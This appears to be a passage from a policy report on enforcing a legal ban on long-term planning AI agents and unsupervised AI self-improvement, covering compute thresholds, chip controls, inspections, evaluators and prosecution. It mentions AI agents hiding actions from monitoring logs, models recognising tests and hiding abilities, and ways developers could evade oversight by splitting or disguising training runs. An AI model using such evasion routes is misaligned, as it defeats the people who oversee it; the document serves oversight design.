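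A law could also require a count of all the compute a developer uses for AI research in a month, whatever the size of the individual runs. Inspectors could use the total to see which companies had the means to automate research on a large scale, and a sudden increase would be a good reason to visit. They could not tell from the total whether people or AI systems had designed the experiments.

### Using a threshold to find developers

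Sara Hooker, a computer scientist quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but they agree with part of this criticism. They want regulators to update the thresholds and combine them with other measures.

The case for thresholds is that training compute, despite its faults, is known early and easy to check. Before training starts, when there is no model to test, a developer already knows roughly how many operations it will use. Compute is also related to danger, though loosely. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), whose co-authors include Bengio and Cohen, argues that more compute makes a loss of control more likely and more damaging, because escaping human control takes skills, such as hacking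 and deception, that weak systems lack.

The effect of a compute threshold depends on whether it defines the crime or only determines whom the government inspects. If it defines the crime, a developer who trains a dangerous agent with compute just below the threshold has done nothing illegal. If it only determines whom the government inspects, it only needs to cover the few companies that could plausibly build such an agent. A company wrongly included would be inspected, but nobody would go to prison for slightly exceeding the threshold.

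An inspection duty can also address much of what a training compute threshold misses. Once a company has trained one model above the threshold, the law could cover all its AI work, including its smaller models, later training and use of agents for research. Such a rule would have covered GPT-5 even if it had used less compute than GPT-4.5, because the same company built both. California's SB 53 already partly follows this approach by applying its strictest duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

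The law would still miss some companies, such as a newcomer that downloads a powerful model and trains it further. It could cover most of these by adding a second condition based on how many AI chips a company owns or rents. The count would need to include chips held by subsidiaries and partners, or a company could avoid inspection by spreading its chips among several firms.

Developers could also use distributed training, in which separate clusters work on one model over the internet. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that thresholds work only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters of chips and models below the threshold are not dangerous. Distributed training could undermine the first condition, and better algorithms undermine the second.

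Aguirre's reporting level of 10¹⁸ operations a second is about the output of 1,000 chips of the 2023 type, so ten clusters of 900 chips would each fall below it. Even if distributed training wasted half of their normal output, together they could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, enough to exceed the threshold in the House bill. The developer would be breaking the law by not reporting the run, but no single data centre would look suspicious.

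*The Closing Window* suggests that governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would make it harder to train large models on them, or lower the size at which monitoring begins. Internet providers could also watch for the pattern of data transfers that training on these clusters produces, though a skilled developer might disguise it. Lowering the size threshold is the simplest option, but it would subject many universities and ordinary businesses to monitoring.

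### Controls built into chips

Aguirre would have the chips enforce some of these limits. Modern phones already contain hardware that prevents them from running unapproved system software and makes them useless to a thief. AI chips could use similar features, with a secret key inside each chip to sign its messages. He describes five functions:

- **Location:** a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 km away.
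- **Connections:** the chip exchanges data only with other chips on an approved list, which limits the size of a cluster.
- **Metering:** the chip performs a licensed number of operations and then stops until it gets permission for more. A licence for 10²¹ operations would last a chip from 2023 about 12 days at full speed.
- **Speed:** the chip cannot run a model faster than a set limit.
- **Attestation:** the chip produces cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of compute that went into a training run.

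Very few companies would have to cooperate. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the chips, and Nvidia, AMD and Google are among the few companies that design them. Aguirre thinks governments could accept ordinary reports at first, beginning with quarterly good-faith estimates, and require cryptographic proof later.

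Only parts of this system exist so far. Aguirre says current chips have the hardware for a first version, and Intel sells processors with features that customers can pay to unlock later. In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it was developing optional software to help customers monitor their chips, including their location. That software is a voluntary tool for honest owners, and falls far short of a lock that can resist an owner who physically possesses the chip and may have years to break it.

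*Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, recommends that the federal government and industry build prototypes, set up hardware for testing them and construct one fully verifiable data centre. It also calls for intelligence agencies to find ways of monitoring compute without the owner's help. These recommendations show how much is still missing. Data centres could not comply with a statute that required them all to have such controls next year, because nobody can yet supply the equipment.

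Lawmakers would also have to decide who could switch the chips off. Another reader of *A Narrow Path* worried that AI companies and data-centre owners would hesitate to use a kill switch because of the high cost to them, and suggested giving it to the regulator and letting companies sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly. Nvidia opposes kill switches altogether and argued in 2025 that they would give hackers and hostile governments a way to attack important systems. Aguirre answers that the chips could require signed permission from several authorities, so that no single one could control them. This would make abuse harder, but if permission had to be renewed every 12 days, a dispute among the authorities could shut down a hospital's computers along with an illegal training run.

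Location checks and metering are therefore better places to start than remote shutdown. Congress could require both in new chips a few years from now, and the meter could just record operations for an inspector to read. Older chips without these features would stay in use but gradually become too slow and expensive to compete. In the meantime, regulators could rely on sales records and electricity use, since a cluster of 100,000 chips needs as much power as a small city.

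Hardware can only measure or limit how much a developer computes. A meter would show the same number of operations for a model that predicts protein shapes as for an agent that plans to take over its owner's accounts. Attestation would prove which code and data the developer used, but someone would still have to read them to work out what the developer was building.

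## Inspecting a developer for prohibited work

A regulator can use chip meters and sales records to decide which companies to visit. Inspectors then have to find out what each company trains its models to do and how much of its research AI systems do without people. Suppose Congress has adopted two rules. One forbids training a large model on rewards for results far in the future. The other forbids AI from changing how a large model learns unless a named person has approved the change. An inspection under these rules could have six steps.

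| Step | Sign of a long-term planning agent | Sign of prohibited self-improvement | What inspectors would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List the clusters and training runs | Heavy reinforcement learning after the main run | Thousands of small runs that no person started | Chips rented in another company's name |
| 2. Read training code, rewards and practice tasks | Rewards that depend on results weeks or years later | Code that lets a model change its successor's training | Deleted code, and rewards that come from another model |
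| 3. Examine records of which agents did which research | Agents that pass plans from one job to the next | Changes without approval, or approvals seconds apart | Work that agents did through engineers' accounts |
| 4. Interview staff | Engineers describe an agent meant to run a business for years | Researchers cannot explain their latest changes | Anything staff do not know or dare not say |
| 5. Test the model | It gives up an early gain for a larger one much later | It improves another model without help | Abilities the model hides |
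| 6. Follow up reports from employees | A project missing from the list | Managers who press reviewers to approve | Projects that very few people know about |

Inspectors need the list of runs first because they use it to choose what to read. Tests are more useful after inspectors have read the code, when they know which abilities the developer was trying to produce.

### Listing the runs

A developer's product announcements are a poor guide to what it has trained. When METR reviewed Anthropic's research this autumn, it learned of three unreleased models that the company had finished training between July and October, and another from 2022, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic gave METR different codenames for these models from the ones it uses internally. A legal inspector would need the internal names because those appear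 in the logs.

Inspectors can check whether a list is complete by adding up the chip time. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, which makes 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the runs on its list account for 6.5 million. Some of the missing 700,000 hours will be idle time and repairs. But if the chips were working at 40% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, they performed:

700,000 × 3,600 × (0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 10²⁴ operations

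One month's chip time is ten times the limit that Scher and colleagues would set on later training, so a developer could use a tenth of it to secretly convert a large model into an agent. Electricity records would help show whether the chips had been in use, since busy chips draw far more power than idle ones.

### Reading the rewards

The reward code is the best evidence that a developer is building a long-term planning agent. Suppose an inspector opens a practice task in which an agent runs a simulated bakery for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. A few lines of code show that the reward depends on the result at the end of the year, whatever the developer calls the project. The simulation takes 20 minutes to run, so the statute should state that simulated time counts. Otherwise, the developer will argue that its agent has a 20-minute horizon.

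A large developer may have thousands of training tasks and buy some of them from contractors, so inspectors also need the right to read the contractors' code. They also need a way to examine rewards that come from a second model, because the code doesn't show which actions that model will score highly. They could have the model score pairs of actions that look equally good today but lead to different results a year later. If it consistently scores the action with the better result higher, it is rewarding long-term planning.

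Prohibited self-improvement is harder to find in the same code. An inspector can find a script that lets a model choose its successor's training data, and can see whether the script stops to wait for a person. But an agent can also write a new training script, as an engineer would, and the script will not show whether the idea came from the agent or a person.

### Establishing who did the research

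METR has the most experience with this third step, and little of the evidence in its reviews consists of direct records. For a 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also lists internal tests of research skill, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff use models. This evidence helps estimate how much AI speeds up a company, but an inspector has to know who designed a particular experiment.

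METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October for its latest assessment, with access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. It reported that research there advances mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous work. This conclusion relied partly on what staff told METR, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Staff had little reason to lie about it this autumn, but they would have a strong one if unsupervised AI research were a crime.

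Surveys are even weaker evidence. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight because people had put little effort into them and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the whole company's. In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

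A better source is the version history, which records each change to a company's code, when it happened and whose account made it. An inspector could see, for example, that an agent proposed a change at 14:02 and that somebody approved it 20 seconds later. If an agent uses an engineer's account, its changes appear under the engineer's name, so a statute should require a separate account for every agent that can change training code.

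The records also have to be complete. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to examine its system for monitoring agents. The researchers found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this. Inspectors who rely on a developer's logs should first look for ways that agents could hide actions from those logs.

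### How many runs to read

Suppose a developer carried out 10,000 training runs last year, ten of them prohibited, and inspectors read 300 at random. They read 3% of the runs, so each prohibited run has a 97% chance of escaping. The chance of finding at least one is about:

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%

Inspectors would have to read about 2,600 runs to raise this to 95%. If each run takes one person two days, a team of six could read 300 in 100 working days but would need nearly four years to read 2,600, so inspectors have to choose where to look.

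| Where inspectors look | Prohibited runs there | Chance of finding one in 300 | Runs to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 runs | 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
| The 1,000 largest | 10 | 97% | 260 |
| The 1,000 that the developer labels as agent training | 5 | 83% | 450 |
| The 1,000 largest, when all the prohibited runs are small | 0 | 0% | Impossible |

A run's size is a better guide than its stated purpose because inspectors can check size against chip time, whereas the developer writes the purpose labels. The third row assumes that half of the prohibited runs are falsely labeled. The last row shows why inspectors should never announce that they will read only large runs. If they instead read 200 of the 1,000 largest runs and 100 of the other 9,000, they have an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten large prohibited runs and an 11% chance of catching at least one of ten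 small ones.

A developer could also split the work. If it divides each of the ten prohibited runs into 100 pieces, there are 1,000 prohibited pieces among about 11,000 runs, and a random sample of 300 will contain about 27 of them. The inspectors then have to recognise a piece, but a hundredth of a training run may look like any other small experiment. If they have a 1% chance of recognising each piece they inspect, their chance of catching the developer is about 24%, slightly worse than before.

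When a developer splits one long run into pieces, inspectors can recover much of the lost information by tracing where each model came from, because every later piece starts from a model that an earlier piece produced. The law could require a record of these links and treat the whole chain as a single run. This would not catch a self-improvement project that consists of thousands of separate experiments, none of which builds on another's model. Inspectors would have to group those experiments by the agent that started them and read each agent's work as a whole.

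### What embedded evaluators can examine now

In September Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with nearly the same access as employees, but the two have delivered very different things.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same tools as its own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The company encourages its staff to speak to them as they would to a colleague. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, METR cannot see customers' data or privileged legal advice, and it normally cannot see the models' architecture (how their parts fit together), which Anthropic fears might leak to rivals. This last restriction could matter to an inspector,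 because a developer might build the search for long-term plans into the architecture.

METR may publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only material in categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object if it removes too much. These terms are much better than those for an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers had only the company's internal risk report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it didn't ask them to remove anything.

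OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and the table lists them beside Anthropic's.

| Evaluator | Works at | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data or legal advice, and normally no model architecture |
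| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement-learning run | One run in the first phase |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of tests that OpenAI runs after training | Six weeks, and no public results on models used only internally |
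| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read its internal Slack, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

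The greater weakness for a prohibition is the limited scope of the inspections. METR's team at Anthropic could probably carry out most of the six steps if Congress passed a ban tomorrow. At OpenAI, METR can choose what to look for within the largest reinforcement-learning run, including saved copies of the model and records of what the agents did in training. That access would be excellent for finding a long-term planning agent in that run, but it wouldn't reveal one anywhere else. As thezvi notes, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

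Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is a good argument for going further than Anthropic has, because bank examiners in the United States work for public agencies, and the bank cannot choose or dismiss them. Anthropic also pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, which has run a joint business group with it since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business at a lab should do this work.

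METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry's own association, says few outside groups can do rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. If a law required inspections of every frontier developer next year, the government would have to compete for a few dozen people, some of whom now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Congress would have to fund training and salaries well before the first inspection, perhaps through a levy on the developers.

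Confidentiality is easier to arrange under a statute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, answered that publishing it would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a reasonable objection to publishing the evidence, but it doesn't justify withholding it from a regulator. Inspectors could give the full report to the agency, and to a court if necessary, while the public received a shorter version.

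### Inspections that a developer cannot refuse

The European Commission has legal powers that these evaluators lack. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and require access to the model through the developer's software or to the source code. It can fine a developer, including for refusing access, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is not clear that the Commission has used these powers yet.

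Source code and documents would cover much of the second step. The other steps would be harder, because the Act's powers over general-purpose models do not appear to include a general right to enter a developer's offices, search its logs and question any employee. Those powers also concern models that companies place on the European market. The models that matter most for self-improvement may be ones that a developer uses only for its own research, like the three that METR learned of at Anthropic. A developer could argue that the Commission has no authority over these. The Commission would also be looking for poor risk management rather than prohibited work.

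The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, would license private organisations to audit frontier developers. Auditors would check whether a developer had met the draft's requirements and whether its safety measures were adequate, which the draft defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor would find adequacy much harder to establish than whether a reward depends on next year's profit, because two honest auditors could read the same files and disagree about the benefits of a model that nobody has used yet.

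Khanna's auditors, who would report directly to an agency, are closer to what a prohibition needs. Stan reports that the agency would also set standards for sealed test environments and kill switches, so its auditors would have something definite to check. A statute should add the right to arrive without notice, copy logs on the spot and interview any employee without a manager present. A developer that knows when an inspection is coming can finish or hide a short training run first.

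### Reports from employees

Employees may be more likely than inspectors to expose a hidden project. Suppose 30 people know about one and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

That is three times the chance of finding one of the ten prohibited runs by reading 300 at random. In practice colleagues influence each other, so the real figure could be much lower in a loyal team. It also falls as AI takes over the work and fewer people know about the project, dropping to 14% if only three do. Employees are therefore least likely to reveal a project in which AI does nearly all the research.

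Several laws already protect whistleblowers. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who writes reward code might not qualify. EU whistleblowing rules have also covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

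A prohibition would itself extend some of this protection. California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who tells the government about a suspected violation of a statute. Training a long-term planning agent is currently legal, but a ban would make it a crime, so the law would then cover an engineer who reported it to the government.

Federal proposals would protect staff in every state. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025, and the House discussion draft contains a section against retaliation. Neither has become law, and Grassley's bill will lapse in January with the other pending bills.

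Protection from dismissal may not be enough to get staff to report prohibited work, since employees of a successful AI company can have millions of dollars in its shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays people 10% to 30% of the money it collects from a case they reported, if the penalties exceed $1 million. A similar reward for reporting prohibited AI work could make up for lost shares, but it would attract weak claims for inspectors to sort through.

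A company can discourage such reports without breaking a whistleblower law, as recent events at OpenAI show. OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. The dismissals may have been justified, but other employees now have a reason to say as little as possible to an evaluator. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo also bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from employees, such as the existence of a hidden run, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

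A legal inspector should not need such confirmation. Staff could report to the agency directly, and a duty to answer truthfully would also protect them, because an employee who had to answer could not easily be accused of volunteering secrets.

### Verification through the chips

Inspectors who read training code also need to know that it is the code the developer really ran. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check this in 2023, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* It has three parts:

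1. Each chip occasionally stores a short fingerprint of the model it is training. Changing the model changes the fingerprint.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every large run, with the code, the data and copies of the model saved along the way.
3. Inspectors collect fingerprints from a sample of chips, ask the developer which run each belongs to, and repeat short stretches of the training to see whether they get the same model.

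A false transcript would fail because the code in it would not produce the model whose fingerprint was on the chip. The method works best for large runs, which leave fingerprints on many chips. If a run used 1,000 of a developer's 100,000 chips, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. For a run on ten chips, the chance would be 3%.

Repeating a stretch of training may not reproduce the original results exactly, even if the developer is honest, because chips that do the same calculation in a different order round slightly differently. Inspectors therefore have to allow small differences, and a clever developer might hide something within that allowance.

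In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways for countries to check each other's AI development. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. In theory, a country would have to defeat all six to cheat without risking detection. They warned that much of the technology had yet to be built or tested against determined opponents.

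Some of the tools needed for inspection already exist. Since about 2023, Nvidia has sold chips that can prove to an outsider which low-level software they are running, and researchers have tested ways of checking training transcripts on small language models. Most of the rest has only been proposed, including chips that store fingerprints of a model, monitoring devices that work across a large cluster, and a full demonstration on a frontier training run. The verifiable data centre that the Institute for Progress wants would be a good place to find out where these tools fail.

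A national law can begin without technical proof of compliance. Rival governments need such proof because neither will let the other's officials read its code, but a domestic inspector with a court order can read a developer's code, copy its logs and question its engineers. Fingerprints would make it harder to show the inspector a false set of files. Even a perfect transcript would show only what ran on the chips. If an engineer started an experiment, the transcript would look the same whether the engineer or an agent had designed it.

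### Observation and judgement

Two weapons treaties show how much an inspectorate adds to a definition based on purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, treats toxic chemicals as weapons unless their owner intends them for permitted purposes and has types and quantities that fit those purposes. Its inspectors cannot observe intentions, but they can compare a factory's stocks and equipment with what it claims to make. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, also defines weapons largely by purpose but has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret programme for years after joining. Negotiators spent much of the 1990s on a system of inspections, which the United States rejected in 2001. Inspections have not prevented every violation of the chemical treaty. Syria joined in 2013, and international investigators later blamed its air force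 for further chemical attacks. But inspections do allow a stated purpose to be checked against physical evidence. Inspectors enforcing a ban on planning agents could similarly compare a developer's training rewards and chip use with the product it claims to be building.

An inspector can observe code, training runs, logs, approvals and test results, but must judge the developer's intent, a model's real ability and the quality of human supervision. A law that forbids certain training rewards mostly avoids the need to judge intent.

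Inspectors would find it harder to avoid assessing what a model can do. Earlier this year Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their written reasoning, which is about as much access as an outside tester could ask for. But a model may recognise a test, and even good evidence can leave it unclear whether a developer has crossed a legal limit. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. Using the private figures, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

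METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. For October, METR estimated that AI had sped up Anthropic's research by a factor of about two, but thought the real figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If a statute made it a crime to double the pace of research with AI, an inspector with 11 weeks of access to the company's data could not say whether Anthropic had broken it. A measured speed-up is a good reason to inspect a developer more closely, but it is too uncertain to define an offence.

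Inspectors can test human supervision more directly. Approval times would show whether reviewers had time to read the changes, and a reviewer who has approved 5,000 without refusing one deserves a closer look. Inspectors could also plant mistakes, much as security agencies send fake bombs through airport scanners. If they submitted ten training changes under an agent's name, each with a serious error that a careful reviewer would catch half the time, such a reviewer would miss all ten only about once in a thousand attempts. A company that approved all ten would find it hard to claim that people were in charge. Inspectors would need to run the test on a copy of the training system so that approved mistakes did not reach a real model.

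## Proving and punishing violations, and stopping the work from moving abroad

After inspectors find prohibited work, a court still has to decide whether anyone committed a crime. Cohen and colleagues propose mandatory reporting and production controls alongside their ban on long-term planning agents. These would make some violations easy to prove, because a jury would not have to work out what the model can do. If a company fails to register a large model as required, prosecutors can prove it from the company's own files. If it sells the model to an unapproved buyer, they can use the sales contract.

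A developer could still report everything honestly and then train a forbidden agent, so prosecutors would sometimes have to rely on the ban itself.

### What a prosecutor would have to prove

In an American criminal trial, the government has to prove every part of the offence beyond reasonable doubt. Under a ban on a type of AI system, it would have to show that the system met the legal definition, when it did so, who was responsible and what that person knew or intended.

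The longest dispute in a prosecution would usually be over whether the law's definition applies. If the law bans superintelligence, the prosecution's experts will present tests in which the system outperforms people, and the defence's experts will present simple tasks that it fails. Both sides will have many examples, because today's models are good at some hard tasks and bad at some easy ones. If the law instead bans certain training rewards, the main evidence is the reward code, which leaves much less to dispute.

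Because abilities emerge gradually, a company may break the law before anyone notices. Suppose a company trains a model from March to June, the model crosses the legal line in May, and nobody notices until a test in July. The June training was illegal, but the staff didn't know it. Experts could estimate when the model crossed the line by testing copies that the company saved during training. It would be easier to prosecute the company for continuing to use the model in August, because by then it knew the test result.

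The Constitution also bars Congress from punishing acts that were legal at the time. Prosecutors could not charge a company for training a model it finished before the ban took effect, but Congress could still forbid the company to run it. The Sanders–Casar bill covers deploying, acquiring and distributing superintelligence as well as developing it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

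Companies are generally liable under federal law for crimes that employees commit at work for the company's benefit. An individual's guilt is harder to prove, because a board may approve the budget, a research director may choose the training rewards and another executive may approve the release. Tom's Guide reports that the bill's prison sentences would apply to "certain company decisionmakers" and to individuals acting outside a company. Congress could simplify prosecutions of individuals by requiring one named executive to sign for each large training run. Chief executives of public companies have had to certify their financial reports since 2002, and wilfully certifying a false one can bring up to 20 years in prison.

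Under the bill, the government would have to prove recklessness, which usually means that a person knew of a serious risk and ignored it. It would not have to prove that an executive knew the system was superintelligent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that many AI companies openly aim to build systems that surpass people at all cognitive tasks. An executive who has promised investors such a system can't easily claim that he never considered the possibility. But he could say he expected it to take another five years, and the jury might believe him if the company's internal forecasts agreed.

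This standard also gives executives a reason to avoid learning about risks. A company that runs few tests will have few documents showing that its managers knew of a danger. Failing to run the required tests should therefore be a separate offence.

### The rule against vague criminal laws

In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause of a federal law that imposed at least 15 years in prison on some people with three previous violent felonies. The clause counted as a violent felony any crime involving conduct that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". The government wanted to use it to count Samuel Johnson's earlier conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun.

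The Court held that a criminal law is unconstitutional if it is too vague to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, or so loose that it invites arbitrary enforcement. To apply the clause, judges had to imagine the typical version of a crime, estimate how risky it was and decide how much risk was too much. The Court had tried to explain the clause in four earlier cases without finding a workable test.

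The current definition in the Sanders–Casar bill, as Common Dreams quotes it, covers an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". It doesn't specify which humans count or what a domain is. Suppose a prosecutor tests a system on 100 kinds of mental work, and it beats the average adult at 85 of them, a typical professional at 55 and the best person in the world at 20. The system would be illegal by the first two comparisons and legal by the third.

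Even if everyone agrees to use professionals, the result depends on how they count domains. If 12 of the 55 successes are different kinds of programming, and the defence persuades the jury that these are one domain, the successes fall from 55 out of 100 to 44 out of 89, just under half.

The definition looks vague in much the same way as the law in *Johnson*, but the government would have a good reply. The Court said it did not object to laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what someone actually did. A jury in an AI case would judge a real system that experts could test, and the need to prove recklessness would protect people who had no warning. The definition might well survive if the first defendant had built a system that beat everyone at nearly everything. It would be harder to defend if the system were borderline, and the Court in *Johnson* rejected the idea that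 a few clear cases can save a vague law.

A ban on models that "recursively self-improve" also clearly covers some cases, such as a model that builds its successor without human help. But developers use AI every day for work that might or might not count, such as grading a new model's answers. A president could therefore have the Justice Department prosecute a company he disliked and ignore a friendlier one doing the same thing. The Court warned about this kind of arbitrary enforcement, and the risk of it makes this phrase more vulnerable than the definition of superintelligence.

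### Precise rules and licensing offences

Supporters of a ban can reply that Congress doesn't have to put every detail in the statute. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the Attorney General temporarily add new drugs to the list of controlled substances, which made it a crime to manufacture them. An AI agency could similarly publish the 100 tests, the human comparison group and the pass mark. It could also tell developers who asked in advance whether the ban covered a planned system.

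Congress should grant that power explicitly, because courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute after *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

Another reply is that most prosecutions need not be about capability at all. The table compares four possible charges.

| Charge | What the jury decides | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Building superintelligence | Whether the system outperforms people in most domains, and whether an executive ignored the risk | Tests, rival experts, internal forecasts |
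| Training a long-term planning agent | Whether training rewarded results far in the future | Reward code |
| Training without a licence | Whether the run was over the limit and the company lacked a licence | Compute records, the agency's register |
| Ignoring an order to stop | Whether work continued after the order arrived | The order, the developer's logs |

The Hawley bill already takes the licensing approach. A developer that released a model above the compute threshold without joining the federal testing programme would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter, and the government would not have to show that the model was dangerous.

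Licensing offences are easier to prove than breaches of a ban on dangerous systems, but they do not cover a dangerous system that a developer trains just below the licensing limit, or one that a licensed developer builds by departing from its approved plan. A good statute would use licensing offences for routine enforcement and keep the ban for the worst cases. It would also make departing from an approved plan an offence, since an inspector can compare the plan with the training records.

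### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Sanders and Casar describe their maximum sentence of 20 years for building a superintelligence as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act is much harsher. It forbids people to "knowingly participate in the development of" an atomic weapon, according to OpenJurist's *42 USC 2122*. The penalty is 25 years to life in prison, with a fine of up to $2 million, according to the text published by GovInfo.

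| Offence | State of mind | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Developing an atomic weapon | Knowing | 25 years to life |
| Breaking the main rules on nuclear material or facility licences | Wilful | Up to 10 years |
| Breaking certain nuclear regulations or orders | Wilful | Up to 2 years |
| Violating the Sanders–Casar bill | Reckless | Up to 20 years |

OpenJurist's *42 USC 2272* lists a maximum prison sentence of ten years, and Counsel Stack's *Violation of sections* lists a maximum of two. If the offender meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, the ten-year maximum rises to life and the two-year maximum to 20 years.

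The bill is stricter than nuclear law in one way, because it requires proof only of recklessness, which is easier to prove than knowledge. Congress added the word "knowingly" to the atomic weapons offence in 2004, according to the amendment notes at Counsel Stack. The difference makes sense because a developer might train a superintelligence while hoping for something weaker, whereas nobody builds an atomic bomb by accident. It also makes sense for a reckless act to carry a lower maximum penalty than a deliberate one.

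The nuclear law's full range of penalties is a better template for an AI statute than its highest penalty alone. The law sets a severe sentence for offences involving nuclear weapons, a moderate one for unlicensed work and a short one for breaking the agency's rules. If the only offence carried a 20-year sentence, prosecutors might never charge a company that trained a model without permission but did no harm.

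### What each punishment would deter

The fine in the Hawley bill would come to at least $365 million a year. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than three days. A court could impose a larger fine, but if a project would bring in $10 billion and the chance of conviction is one in four, the fine would have to exceed $40 billion to make the project unprofitable on average. Fines are better suited to late reports and missing records, where the company gains little by breaking the law.

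Prison threatens executives personally, since a company can often cover a manager's legal costs but can't serve the sentence. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the likelihood of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment. A two-year sentence that executives expect to serve may therefore deter them more than a 20-year sentence they don't expect to face.

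Some executives might accept even a high risk of prison because they believe a rival will otherwise build superintelligence first. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has given roughly this reason for taking part in the race. Such executives have less reason to break the law if they can see that it stops their rivals too, so even-handed enforcement helps deter violations.

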